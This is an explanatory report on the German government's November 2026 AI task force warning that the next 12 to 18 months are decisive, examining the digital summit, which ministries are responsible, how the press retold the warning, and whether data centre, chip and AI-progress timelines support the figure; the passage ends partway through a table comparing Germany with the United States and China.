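# The German government's November 2026 warning that the next 12 to 18 months are decisive for its place in AI

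## Who makes AI policy in Germany, and what is the digital summit?

On 2 November 2026 the German federal government warned that the next twelve to eighteen months will decide whether the country keeps up with the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI). The warning came from the AI task force (KI-Taskforce), a group of federal ministries that had been reviewing the government's AI policy since July. It released its final report, "Deutschland als KI-Nation 2030" (Germany as an AI nation 2030), on the first day of the government's digital summit in Berlin. The news agency dpa reported the story that morning under the headline *'Zeitfenster schließt sich bald'* (2026), roughly "the window is closing soon".

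Many offices in Berlin have a hand in AI policy, which is why the government wanted a task force in the first place.

### The summit

The digital summit (Digital-Gipfel) is the federal government's yearly conference on digital policy. The 2026 summit took place on 2 and 3 November under the English motto "Shaping AI: safe, sovereign, competitive". *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung am 2. und 3. November in Berlin* (2026) reported in August that the government had booked the Wilhelm-Hallen, a venue in the Berlin district of Reinickendorf. The digital ministry, which was in charge of the event, expected more than 1,000 guests. *Regierung lädt zu Digitalgipfel* (Knauth, 2026) listed among them digital ministers from Europe and Canada, officials from the European Commission and the German states, and people from business, science and society.

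Digital minister Karsten Wildberger opened the conference on Monday morning by saying Germany was "still too slow" on AI, according to dasTECHNO's *Digital-Gipfel 2026* (2026). The first panel, on simplifying digital rules, included Wildberger, Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, and Siemens chief executive Roland Busch. In his speech, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said an "epochal change" is shifting power and resources on a huge scale, and that politics should keep to the pace of human life. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, found little of that caution in the rest of the speech, which was mostly about what AI could solve.

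Almost the whole summit was about AI. In a keynote on the second day, Wildberger divided the German debate into a "Team Yes" and a "Team No", and invited everyone to join the first. Critics objected to both the tone and the guest list. Menhard (2026) reported in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* that the organisers had either not invited civil society groups or had moved them to side events, and Leisegang also noticed that they were largely missing. Both writers are openly unhappy with the summit, but their accounts agree on this point. The ministry's guest list, which includes "society", could still be accurate if it counts groups at side events.

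German politicians constantly use the word "sovereign", the middle word of the motto. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state and its firms to choose, run and replace digital technology without depending on a foreign supplier or government. For example, a town hall might use one American company's software to write letters, store files and hold video calls. If the company doubled its price, or Washington ordered it to stop serving the town hall, a sovereign town hall could move its files to another supplier and open as usual the following week. It would not need to write its own software. A year earlier, Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had devoted a summit to European digital sovereignty, where Leisegang recalls both men arguing energetically for more independence from China and the United States.

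### The chancellor, the digital ministry and everyone else

Merz leads the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and governs in coalition with its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and the Social Democrats (SPD). A German chancellor sets the broad lines of policy, but under the constitution each minister runs their own ministry. AI affects research, industry, energy, policing, defence, schools and the civil service, so no single minister is responsible for all of it.

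The Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS), or digital ministry, comes closest to being in charge of AI policy. It was created in May 2025, when the current government took office, and Wildberger has led it from the start. heise online's *Digital Minister wants to make Germany the "driving force of Europe"* noted that he belonged to no party when he took the job, though news reports now list him as CDU. In May 2026 he told parliament that the ministry had begun with seven people and an empty office, and that a year later it had 550 staff from six ministries (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*).

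Wildberger is also responsible for how Germany applies the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. In March 2026 he argued for the German implementing law by telling parliament about a young founder from Munich whose first customer was an American company because the legal framework there moved faster. Germany was already late by then. In an inquiry published by the Bundestag, members of parliament had complained that the government should have told the public by 2 August 2025 how to reach the responsible authorities, and that it did not yet have even a draft law naming them.

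The digital ministry's ability to steer the other ministries is disputed. In another inquiry, published with the government's reply of 6 May (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), opposition members wrote that the country needs a digital ministry able to coordinate across departments, and that after one year Wildberger's did not seem to have taken on that role yet. Criticism from the opposition is to be expected, but eight weeks later the Chancellery itself concluded that the government's AI policy needed better coordination.

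The research ministry (BMFTR), under Dorothee Bär, has the strongest rival claim to AI policy. It publishes the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the government's innovation programme for six key technologies, including AI. BMFTR's *Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the AI part of that programme, sets out the government's aim for AI to account for 10% of the country's economic output by 2030. According to *German government publishes technology roadmaps for six key technologies*, five ministries (research, economics, digital, labour and transport) share responsibility for the content of the agenda's roadmaps, and others contributed.

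The detailed version of the AI roadmap divides responsibility among many bodies. For example, one milestone is a substantial rise by 2030 in the number of AI products and applications from Germany. BMFTR lists the ministries for research, economics, digital affairs, agriculture and the environment as responsible for it, along with the federal states, and names business and the universities as partners, so it would be hard to say who was at fault if the number did not rise.

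Katherina Reiche's economics ministry deals with AI as a matter of industry and competition. In her foreword to the *Abschlussbericht*, the final report of the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, an expert commission on competition and AI, Reiche described the commission's job as making practical recommendations for getting Germany and Europe ahead while keeping markets open. The interior and defence ministries deal with AI as a security matter. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, proposed that a German institute for testing advanced AI should send regular reports to the digital ministry, the Chancellery, the interior ministry, the defence ministry and the National Security Council.

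### Where "AI nation" comes from

The three governing parties adopted the term "AI nation" (KI-Nation) in their 2025 coalition agreement, the document in which German parties agree on their programme before forming a government. The term is a political label with no technical definition, but it ordinarily means a country near the front of the field. For example, ATHENE, a German research centre for cybersecurity, writes in its AI roadmap that the right strategy could bring Germany into the group of leading AI nations by 2030.

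The task force put the same year in the title of its report. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out in *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) that the current parliament's term ends in 2029, a year before the deadline. The ministers who set the goal may therefore be out of office by the time anyone checks whether Germany has met it.

### Who set up the task force?

News reports differ on who set up the AI task force. In its story of 2 November, dpa names the National Security Council. Four months earlier, another news agency, dts, reported that the Chancellery, the chancellor's own office, had decided to create it. The dts report, carried by Unternehmen-Heute as *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce*, relies on an invitation letter obtained by the news outlet Politico.

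Knowing what the council is makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. The National Security Council (Nationaler Sicherheitsrat) is a committee of the federal cabinet. Merz promised it in the 2025 election campaign, and the government created it that August, according to *National Security Council (Germany)*, an encyclopaedia entry. It replaces the Federal Security Council and has a wider brief. Bitkom's *Sicherheitsrat muss Cyberraum in den Blick nehmen* (2025) summarises its tasks as coordinating the main questions of security policy, developing strategy, looking ahead and drawing up a common assessment of the situation. The council sits in the Chancellery, and the chancellor chairs it.

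So the council and the Chancellery make their decisions in the same building, under the same leader. Merz chaired the council's meeting on Monday 8 June 2026, and *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat will KI-Sicherheitsinstitut gründen* (2026) reported its plan for a national institute to examine AI risks. The next day Bitkom (2026) welcomed the decision and called the body the German AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). About three weeks later the Chancellery invited the ministries to the task force's first meeting, where the agenda included the state of the plans for the institute.

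Most likely, the council gave the political order and the Chancellery carried it out by writing the letters and hosting the meeting. It is unclear whether the council made its decision at the June session or later. The task force's origin matters little, except that a task force that grew out of a security committee will tend to treat AI as a matter of national security as well as economic growth. The Chancellery did so in the invitation letter, writing that events of recent "weeks and months" had shown how important AI is for Germany's security and competitiveness before it mentioned the common goal of an AI nation.

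### What the Chancellery asked for, and from whom

The task force's first job was to list everything the federal government was already doing on AI and, by October, to combine those activities into a coherent whole. The Chancellery also wanted the ministries to pool their resources and coordinate more efficiently. The ministries added the warning about the next 12 to 18 months during the work. The mandate, as dts reported it, did not include a forecast of the global AI race or a date by which Germany had to act.

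Every federal ministry was to send one state secretary, an official who ranks directly below the minister and can therefore make commitments on the ministry's behalf. In the digital ministry, for example, the organisation chart published in May (BMDS, 2026) shows only one state secretary, Richter, who oversees all five divisions. The first meeting was due in the Chancellery on the evening of Thursday 2 July. Besides the security institute, the agenda covered the state of AI in general, each ministry's own inventory, and AI in foreign and security policy.

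The digital ministry led the work. Below the state secretaries, five groups of specialists were to do the detailed work on frontier AI, AI security, AI infrastructure, AI and society, and AI applications. The digital ministry had a seat in all five groups and coordinated them, which gave it more influence over the result than any other ministry.

Two of those group names contain ideas that are central to most of the German debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that led the field a year ago may no longer be one. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a photographed letter from the tax office and draft a reply may well be using a frontier model. The same model could also translate a novel or write a computer program. An email spam filter is also AI, but it isn't a frontier model because it does only one job.

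The infrastructure group dealt mostly with compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. In the tax letter example, the phone sends the photograph to a data centre, where specialised chips work out the answer, and then displays the result. Each answer uses a little compute, and training the model took vastly more. An AI data centre also needs software, an energy supply and buildings, according to EFI (2026), the commission of experts that advises the government on research and innovation. Because the data centre can be abroad, a country where many people use AI every day can still have little compute of its own.

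The Chancellery had a tight timetable. It wanted a short interim report by the end of August, results from the groups by the end of September, and a consistent government-wide position in time for the digital summit. The task force met the last deadline, and Wildberger presented its report at the summit.

Only ministries belonged to the task force. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, stresses this and describes the result as the ministries talking to themselves. By contrast, the government held 26 rounds of talks with the federal states, scientists and industry between January and April 2026 for the roadmaps of the Hightech Agenda. Limiting the task force to ministries made some sense, since its purpose was to get them to agree with one another, but it also meant that no company, researcher or critic took part when they settled on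 twelve to eighteen months as the decisive period.

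## What exactly did the government say about the next 18 months?

Journalists made the warning public shortly before the task force presented it at the summit. Politico reported on the document first. dpa then obtained a copy and published its own story, *'Zeitfenster schließt sich bald'*, at 10:24 a.m. on 2 November. Regional newspapers such as the Rhein-Zeitung and the Pforzheimer Zeitung ran dpa's story on their websites, so many readers probably saw the agency's wording before the ministries' own.

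The two wordings differ in ways that affect what Germany is supposed to have done, and by when.

### The wording of the warning

According to dpa, the task force says Germany is in a strong position, particularly in research, but risks falling further and further behind the United States and China. It says the window for narrowing the gap will soon close, making the next 12 to 18 months decisive for setting the country's course.

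The sentence about the window is a direct quotation: "Das Zeitfenster, um diesen Abstand zu verringern, schließt sich bald." The agency put the sentence about the months into indirect speech, which German marks by changing the verb ("seien" instead of "sind"), so it may have shortened the original slightly. The figure is not in doubt, because *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026), a separate news report from the same day, also gives twelve to eighteen months.

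The task force called the next twelve to eighteen months decisive for the "Weichenstellung", literally the setting of railway points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. German politicians use the word for decisions that fix a direction for years and are hard to reverse. The twelve to eighteen months are therefore the time for making such decisions, and the results can come later.

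In the quoted sentence, the ministries say only that the window will close "soon". The 12 to 18 months appear in the next sentence, which is about decisions. Most readers will conclude that the window closes in 12 to 18 months. The ministries probably meant that, since they joined the sentences with "therefore", but they did not state it outright. These two sentences alone would therefore not show that an important German decision in the summer of 2028 had come too late.

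### How the press retold it

dpa opened its story with a stronger claim. The government, it wrote, expects "die nächsten eineinhalb Jahre" (the next year and a half) to decide "ob Deutschland den Anschluss hält" (whether Germany keeps up).

By writing "a year and a half", dpa kept the later end of the task force's range, 18 months, and dropped the earlier one, 12 months. If a ministry planned to get a law on data centres through parliament in March 2028, it would be on time by dpa's opening sentence but four months past the earlier end of the range. A range can mean that the ministries were unsure of the deadline or that they consider some decisions more urgent than others, and readers who see only "a year and a half" would not learn of either possibility.

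dpa also turned a claim about when to take decisions into a claim about how the race ends. Suppose the government orders a large data centre in early 2028 and the building opens in 2030. By the task force's wording, Germany has acted in time, and nobody can yet say whether it was enough. By dpa's wording, the period that settles the matter is over before the first chip is running. The reverse can happen too: a government can take every decision on schedule and still fall behind, because the projects go wrong or because its competitors move faster.

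The task force's targets fit the more cautious reading. It wants the number of AI start-ups in Germany to triple by 2030, and its other main targets are also set for that year. If the ministries had expected to know the result by May 2028, they would have had little reason to wait until 2030 to measure success.

The verb also differs slightly. "Keep up" suggests that Germany is still level with the leaders, but the task force wrote about narrowing a gap, which means Germany is already behind.

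The dpa story isn't wrong. An opening sentence has to be short, and the agency gave the full range three sentences later. The ministries also encouraged the dramatic reading by writing about a closing window. But people who quote only the first line make the government's forecast sound firmer than it was.

The next day, Leisegang paraphrased the warning for netzpolitik.org, writing that the government "supposedly" has a maximum of 18 months to set the course, and that otherwise Germany will be left behind in the global race. He kept the idea of a period for decisions but turned the range of 12 to 18 months into a deadline, with a consequence for missing it. The word "supposedly" shows that he doubts the deadline.

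The warning soon dropped out of the headlines. The Rhein-Zeitung first ran the story under *'Zeitfenster schließt sich bald'*, with an introduction about strong pressure on the government to act. It later changed the headline to *Shake Hands mit Maschine* (2026) but kept the article's number and time stamp. The new version led with Merz greeting a humanoid robot at the summit and insisting that people must stay at the centre. By the end of the week, the trade paper Behörden Spiegel was treating the document as a list of jobs for the ministries. In *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag* ("not a report, a work order"), Menzel (2026) described it as the government's first joint AI roadmap. That description is closer to the meaning of "Weichenstellung" than dpa's opening line was.

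### The dates

The 12 to 18 months end between 2 November 2027 and 2 May 2028 if counted from publication. The ministries may have started counting earlier, since the specialist groups were due to deliver their results by the end of September, but that would make both dates only about a month earlier.

The next regular federal election falls after the 12 to 18 months end. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires an election between 46 and 48 months after a new Bundestag first meets. The current Bundestag first met on 25 March 2025, so the election is due between late January and late March 2029, unless the coalition collapses first.

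| Date | Event | Months after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | The task force presents its report | 0 |
| 2 November 2027 | Earlier end of the window | 12 |
| 2 May 2028 | Later end of the window | 18 |
| Late January to late March 2029 | Next regular federal election | about 27 to 29 |
| January to December 2030 | Target year for the "AI nation" | 38 to 50 |

The whole window therefore falls within the current government's term, ending at the latest about nine to eleven months before the 2029 election. The ministers who endorsed the warning are thus responsible for the decisions that the task force calls urgent. Voters will be able to check whether those ministers took the decisions, but it will be too early to judge most of the results.

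Eighteen months is also a short time in German government. On the normal timetable, the 2028 federal budget is the only one the coalition will both draft and pass within the window. Parliament usually votes on the next year's budget in late November, which would be a few weeks after the 12-month mark. A large new spending programme that misses the 2028 budget would have to wait for the 2029 one, unless the government found the money by some exceptional route.

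The next yearly summit will probably fall near the 12-month mark. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), a commentary on the chancellor's speech, urged the government to get going and not let the subject drift until then. Such a delay would use up about two thirds of an 18-month window, or all of a 12-month one.

### What Merz and Wildberger said about speed

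Chancellor Merz called for Germany and Europe to move faster in the international AI competition, according to *POLITIK/ROUNDUP* (2026), a summary by the financial news service dpa-AFX. Another dpa-AFX story, *Merz* (2026), led with his demand that AI development consistently follow human values. The web portal freenet ran a story under the same headline, with an introduction that stressed his caution. It said that AI often develops faster than politicians can act, but that he does not see this as a reason for haste at any price.

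The two positions are compatible if they apply to different things. A government can build data centres quickly and still take its time deciding what AI should be allowed to do in schools or courts. Leisegang quotes Merz as wanting politics to respond to the upheaval in a level-headed way, guided by values. But a deadline is a reason to hurry, so the chancellor's remark about the pace of human life is in some tension with the report's limit of eighteen months for setting the country's course.

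Merz conveyed urgency in other ways. Euronews' *Merz beim Digitalgipfel* (2026) quoted his phrase "storm of technological transformation" in its headline. He also set a higher bar than the task force did. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie quotes him as saying that "only if we are front-runners can we be sovereign". Germany could narrow the gap within the window, as the task force asks, and still not be a front-runner. Merz conceded that Germany's own models are not ready and said that German companies will have to rely on foreign ones until they are. In the passages the Zentrum reports, he gave no date for when the German models will be ready.

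Wildberger was more impatient. dasTECHNO quotes his opening remark that Germany is "still too slow", but it labels the article as AI-assisted, so the quote is weak evidence for his exact words. The message does agree with better accounts. Leisegang reports him as arguing that Germany will manage a "comeback" only if it embraces AI, and Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026) summarized his aims as speed and trust. The Euronews article also reports that he wanted to bring the public along, a softer message than his division of the country into "Team Yes" and "Team No" on the same day.

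Merz and Wildberger probably did not repeat the figure of 12 to 18 months on stage. Leisegang and the Zentrum both quote several passages from Merz's speech, and none of them includes it. Leisegang mentions the 18 months but attributes them to the task force. Both pieces are short commentaries with other concerns, so Merz may still have mentioned the period in passing. Wildberger's remarks about slowness and a comeback contain no deadline either, but he presented the report that does, so he can hardly disown the figure.

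## Why twelve to eighteen months?

The ministries gave plenty of reasons for hurrying but, as far as has been reported, no calculation behind the twelve to eighteen months. dpa's *'Zeitfenster schließt sich bald'*, Hesse's (2026) *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* on the tech blog mobiFlip, and the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie all summarise the task force's argument, but none mentions a forecast, a model or an outside source for the figure. It is most likely a judgement the ministries agreed on.

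It could still be a good judgement. Counting back from the government's 2030 target for data centres gives almost the same dates, if Germany builds as quickly as the government hopes.

### The task force's argument

The ministries start with money. According to the Zentrum's summary of their introduction, the United States and China are putting more into computing infrastructure than the European Union's entire annual budget. It is reasonable to expect the gap to grow, because much of the money that companies commit in 2026 will become working data centres only over the following years. But the gap will also keep growing after the 12 to 18 months if the International Energy Agency is right. It expects the United States to invest about five times as much as Europe in data centres up to 2030, according to *Europa hinkt beim Ausbau von KI-Infrastruktur hinterher* (WKO, 2026), from Austria's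 chamber of commerce.

The task force also argues from the speed of the technology, which in the Zentrum's paraphrase already overwhelms the state, its citizens and most companies. A country that waits a year misses more when a technology is changing quickly. But latecomers also benefit from rapid change. A data centre that opens in 2029 can use better chips than one that opened in 2027, and a company that adopts AI late avoids paying for the weaker early tools. The ministries would need to show that Germany would lose more by waiting than it would gain. That may well be true, but the speed of the technology isn't enough to show it.

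The ministries also fear that the gap will keep growing. A steadily growing gap is a reason to act sooner, but it doesn't set a deadline. There is a deadline only if, at some point, catching up becomes much harder than it was a few months before.

The ministries write that whoever fails to build the technological foundations, talent, infrastructure and applications in time will depend on other people's decisions in the long run. In a recent example, the US administration put the newest models of the American AI company Anthropic under export controls in June 2026, which cut off foreign users, according to *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, a motion before the Bundestag. The Chancellery wrote its invitation to the task force at about that time and may have meant this case when it mentioned recent events.

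The export controls are good evidence that dependence is a real problem, but they show that Germany was already dependent in 2026, so they do little to support a deadline in 2027 or 2028. The ministries must therefore mean that the dependence will become much harder to reverse after that deadline, and this is the claim that most needs an argument.

Hesse also reports a more hopeful reason, which is that Germany has strengths in research and industry and must turn them into commercial applications faster. German manufacturers have data and know-how about machines and factories that American AI companies mostly lack. This advantage shrinks if those companies, or Chinese manufacturers, collect similar data, so Germany could have only a limited time to use it. To say how long, someone would have to estimate how quickly competitors are catching up in industrial data.

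### Where the number might have come from

The 39-page report could contain a derivation that these writers didn't think worth mentioning. But if the government had used a model to calculate the deadline, it would have had strong reason to publicize that at the summit.

Christian Grams, who read the whole report, notes in his blog post *KI-Nation 2030* (Grams IT, 2026) that, according to the chapter on procedure, the ministries used the report to draft messages specifically for the summit. A deadline twelve to eighteen months away makes a good message because it is close enough to create pressure but leaves ministers time to act. Precision may therefore not have been the main concern, though this doesn't show that the ministries invented the figure for the summit.

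Four weeks later, on 30 November, the same figure appeared in a "blueprint" that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, handed to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., quotes the blueprint's estimate that Europe has "around 12 to 18 months" to create momentum and direction. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) also put the figure in its headline.

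Snabe's matching estimate counts as confirmation only if he and the German government arrived at the range independently. He may have taken it from the government, or both may have picked it up from the same conversations among European officials and executives. In B.T.'s account, he offers it as an assessment, again with no calculation.

The two estimates also concern different goals. The German ministries want to narrow the gap with the United States and China. Snabe concedes that Europe is "far behind" in developing AI and sees its chance in using it, especially in the physical world, such as in health and transport. The deadlines for these two goals are unlikely to fall in the same half-year, so "twelve to eighteen months" has probably become a common way for European officials to say "very soon".

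Snabe was due to deliver a conventional report in March 2027, but he published the shorter blueprint about four months earlier because, he said, AI was moving too fast to wait.

The opening of Austria's draft AI strategy, the Bundeskanzleramt's *KI-Agenda* (2026), makes nearly the same argument as the German government but doesn't specify a number of months. It says that Austria is at a tipping point, that countries that use the new possibilities early can strengthen their position, and that those that miss the necessary changes risk new dependencies.

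### Counting back from 2030

Data centres are the most likely source of a real deadline, because they take years to build. An operator needs planning permission and a grid connection, which may require new lines or a new substation, and then has to construct the building and install the chips. Some of this can happen in parallel, but the centre can't operate until every step is finished. If the government wants a certain capacity by 2030, operators must therefore start by a certain date.

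The following calculation is a reconstruction. The ministries have not given it as their reason for the figure, and it may have played no part in their choice.

Estimating the window requires a goal and the time an operator needs to bring a data centre into operation. In a speech on 7 May 2026 reviewing his ministry's first year, Wildberger promised to quadruple Germany's data centre capacity for AI by 2030 (Bundesregierung, 2026). The task force kept that goal, with 2025 as the starting point. According to Grams IT, it wants data centres to start operating no more than two and a half years after the application.

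"By 2030" could mean the first day of that year or the last. Counting back two and a half years gives 1 July 2027 or 30 June 2028, so the last useful applications would be filed between those dates. The task force's window ends between November 2027 and May 2028, which is within that period.

The match is striking, but it depends heavily on the two and a half years.

| Time from application to operation | Last application date if "by 2030" means 1 January 2030 | Last application date if it means 31 December 2030 |
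|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 January 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| 2.5 years (the task force's target) | 1 July 2027 | 30 June 2028 |
| 3 years | 1 January 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| 4 years | 1 January 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| 5 years | 1 January 2025 | 31 December 2025 |

The two and a half years are a target for 2030. German projects probably take longer now, or the ministries would hardly have needed to set the target. An operator who applies in 2027 will probably face procedures closer to today's, and a slow grid connection alone could delay the project past 2030. If the whole process takes four years, an operator must start by 31 December 2026, only two months after the warning, to finish by the end of 2030. If it takes five, the deadline was the end of 2025, before the task force existed.

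Before a company can apply, the government also has to settle its rules and any subsidies, and the company has to find a site, customers and money. If this takes six months, the political decisions would have to come between January and December 2027, or two to fourteen months after the warning. Those dates are for the last project. Germany needs many data centres to quadruple capacity, and they can't all apply at once, so the earlier projects would need those decisions sooner.

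So the realistic deadline for data centres is probably earlier than the task force's. If the government waited until spring 2028 to take its main decisions, it would still be within the eighteen months but would very probably miss its 2030 target.

In a study of Germany's need for AI compute, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer propose three strategies for expanding capacity by the end of 2028. A project that takes two and a half years would have had to start by 30 June 2026, two days before the task force first met, so Germany has to rely on projects already under way or build faster than the task force's own target. Their study also finds that, besides the two giants, France, Britain, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are all expanding more ambitiously than Germany, even if Germany gets a planned European "gigafactory" with 100,000 AI chips.

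More basically, the calculation only gives the last date for meeting a target that the government chose. If the government had chosen 2032, the same arithmetic would put the last application between mid-2029 and mid-2030. A data centre that opens in 2032 would be late by the government's plan, but German companies could still use it. To show that missing the target would close the window, the ministries need to identify some outside change that makes building later much less useful.

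Competitors' growth could be that change. Snabe wants to raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute from under 5% to 15% by 2030. If the world total quadrupled by then, Europe would need at least twelve times its current capacity to reach 15%. Germany's planned quadrupling would only maintain its present share. The later a country builds, the less the same added capacity helps it get to or near the front, although this effect, too, is gradual.

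### Chips, contracts and people

A few other mechanisms could limit how long Germany has to act. The task force mentions some of them in its published argument, but nobody has reported that it ties any of them to 2027 or 2028.

Chip supply is the most obvious possible reason for a deadline. When factories can't keep up with demand for AI processors and memory, customers who ordered early and in bulk get their deliveries first. This would create a deadline in 2027 or 2028 if the largest buyers reserved most of the rest of the decade's production in those years. If they have already done so, Germany's chance passed before the warning. If new factories open in 2028, or demand falls, a late buyer may get chips sooner and for less money. Snabe recommends a European design house for microchips, which would eventually help reduce dependence on foreign suppliers but could hardly deliver chips in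 quantity by May 2028.

The risk that customers will become tied to one supplier fits the dates better. By 2030, the task force wants at least 80% of large companies and 55% of small and medium-sized ones to use AI, and 90% of federal authorities to use it for some of their core work. Many of these companies and authorities will have to choose their first supplier in the next few years.

A pump maker in Swabia might build its customer service around an American model. It would connect the model to its order database, test the answers, have a lawyer check the contract and train forty employees. Replacing the model later might take an afternoon, but repeating the tests, the legal check and some of the training could take months, so the company would switch only for a much better offer. If most German companies adopt American models this way in 2027 and 2028, a German supplier that arrives in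 2029 will find few customers looking for a new supplier.

This is true only if most companies choose a supplier within the window and switching stays expensive. The second condition is uncertain, because companies can write contracts and software that make it easy to switch models. Merz has also conceded that German models are not ready, so the faster companies adopt AI now, the more of them will start with a foreign supplier. By encouraging adoption, the government could therefore hasten the dependence that its sovereignty policy is meant to prevent.

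Researchers like to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, and investors follow them. The task force includes talent among the things a country must build in time, so it partly makes this argument itself. But talent and money have been gathering in the same places for years, with no obvious turning point. A deadline in 2027 or 2028 would depend on a particular event, such as the few German companies that train large models running out of money or moving abroad.

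One of the task force's targets does imply a rough deadline. The task force wants Germany to have a part in at least three European frontier AI labs by 2030. A lab that starts in mid-2028 would have about two years to hire staff, get chips and train a competitive model, which is very little time. If Germany is serious about this target, the decisions to found these labs do belong in the 12-to-18-month window.

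The ministries' own strategy gives a reason to doubt that the window closes for good. According to the Zentrum, part of the plan for frontier AI is to fund research on new kinds of AI and chips in the hope of "leapfrogging", or overtaking the leaders by skipping a stage. This makes sense only if a country that has fallen behind can sometimes get ahead again. Nobody can schedule such a breakthrough, and a government would be unwise to count on one, but if one is possible, it could come after 2028.

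### How fast will AI itself change?

The most serious reason to expect a closing window comes more from the debate about AI progress than from the accounts of the report. AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, including for the next model. Better models can therefore speed up the research that leads to better models. If this effect becomes strong enough, a lab that is six months behind could fall a year behind, and then two, without slowing down.

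The deadline would fall in 2027 or 2028 only if this acceleration became decisive at about that time and the leading companies kept most of the benefit. If they sold access to their best models, or competitors copied their methods within a few months, everyone would speed up. An earlier acceleration would make the German plan too late, and a weaker one would give Germany more time.

Bitkom, the digital industry's association, gives some support to the faster view. In its July position paper, *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), Bitkom cites expert estimates and current trends and considers it plausible, though not certain, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. It defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities.

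One of those trends comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Bitkom cites a doubling about every three months. At that rate, the length would grow 16-fold in twelve months and 64-fold in eighteen. If AI systems could do one-hour tasks at the start, they could do 64-hour tasks, or eight working days of work, after eighteen months.

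The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months. At that slower rate, task length would grow about sixfold in eighteen months. A country half a year behind would have models that can handle tasks a quarter as long as the leaders' models can if task length doubles every three months, and a little more than half as long if it doubles every seven.

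Bitkom represents companies that sell digital technology, so it gains from a sense of urgency, but it doesn't overstate its case here. Its forecast covers the ten years from 2030 to 2040, which is much too broad to support the task force's figure, a window whose two ends are only six months apart. A government that wants to be ready for AGI in 2030 has good reason to take its main decisions by 2028, but if AGI comes in 2040, by the same reasoning it could wait until 2038.

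Other researchers expect AI to change the economy more slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI's effects will take decades to spread. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products well. The last step depends on how fast companies, professions and laws adapt, and more capable models don't speed that up much. A hospital may have to retrain staff, agree on who is liable for mistakes and rebuild its records before it benefits much from a system it can already buy.

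The two views are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Models can improve very quickly while hospitals and pump makers change slowly. This suggests that Germany has two windows, although the task force applied one figure to both. The window for building frontier models may be very short, and could be less than eighteen months if the fastest forecasts are right. The window for using AI well in industry is probably longer, since American and Chinese companies have to go through the same slow changes.

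### Earlier deadlines

German ministers have urged quick action on AI before. Earlier in 2026, economics minister Reiche wrote in her foreword to the final report of the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz that AI was changing markets with a momentum that allowed no delay, and that "whoever does not act now" would not shape tomorrow. She gave no deadline, so nobody can check whether Germany acted in time.

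The national AI strategy of November 2018 was more specific. In it, the government promised about 3 billion euros for AI through 2025 and at least 100 additional professorships. According to the OECD's summary, its main aims included securing Germany's competitiveness and making Germany and Europe leading places to develop and use AI. The government published an interim report a year later and updated the strategy in December 2020, partly in response to the pandemic.

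The strategy fell short of its central aim, and the ministries' own warning eight years later is evidence of that. Germany might be further behind without the strategy, though, and research, which the professorships were meant to support, is still a German strength. Turning good research into products that people buy was the country's weak point then, and Hesse reports that it still is.

A firm deadline has not always helped either. The Onlinezugangsgesetz, a 2017 law, required federal, state and local authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022, but they missed the deadline by a wide margin. Grams IT groups this law with the 2018 strategy and the old copper telephone network, which still has no switch-off date. The task force's window is not legally binding and is less than a third as long as the more than five years the authorities had.

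Some of the newer goals have already changed. In its AI roadmap, the research ministry aimed for four times as many AI start-ups in 2030 as in 2025, but the task force aims for only three times as many. If both count from the same year, the government lowered its target within months while telling the public that the matter had become more urgent.

The follow-up may be better this time. According to Hesse, the state secretaries will meet at least once a quarter and check their progress against the plan. That gives them about four to six meetings over the 12 to 18 months, enough to notice a delay while they can still correct it.

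The government has already used up a good deal of time. The coalition took office in May 2025 promising an AI nation. According to Grams, the ministries admit in the report that they had no common understanding of the term until now, eighteen months later.

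## How far behind the United States and China is Germany?

Germany is far behind in compute, investment and AI models, the measures that matter most for building AI. The gap with the United States is already growing in all three, although the task force presents a constantly growing gap as a future danger. Germany does better in research, and its companies are adopting AI quickly.

The fullest comparison is EFI's *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), the AI chapter of the expert commission's yearly report to the government. Two figures in the table below come from other sources. Germany's share of the world's compute is an estimate from *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025), and the comparison of models uses scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and data centres.

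| Measure | Germany or Europe | United States | China | Gap with the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, 2025 | Germany: under 2% of the world total | about six times China's | about a sixth of the US figure | widening |
| Spending on AI, 2023 | Germany: €22.1 billion (0.53% of GDP) | €310 billion (1.22% of GDP) | no comparable figure | widening |
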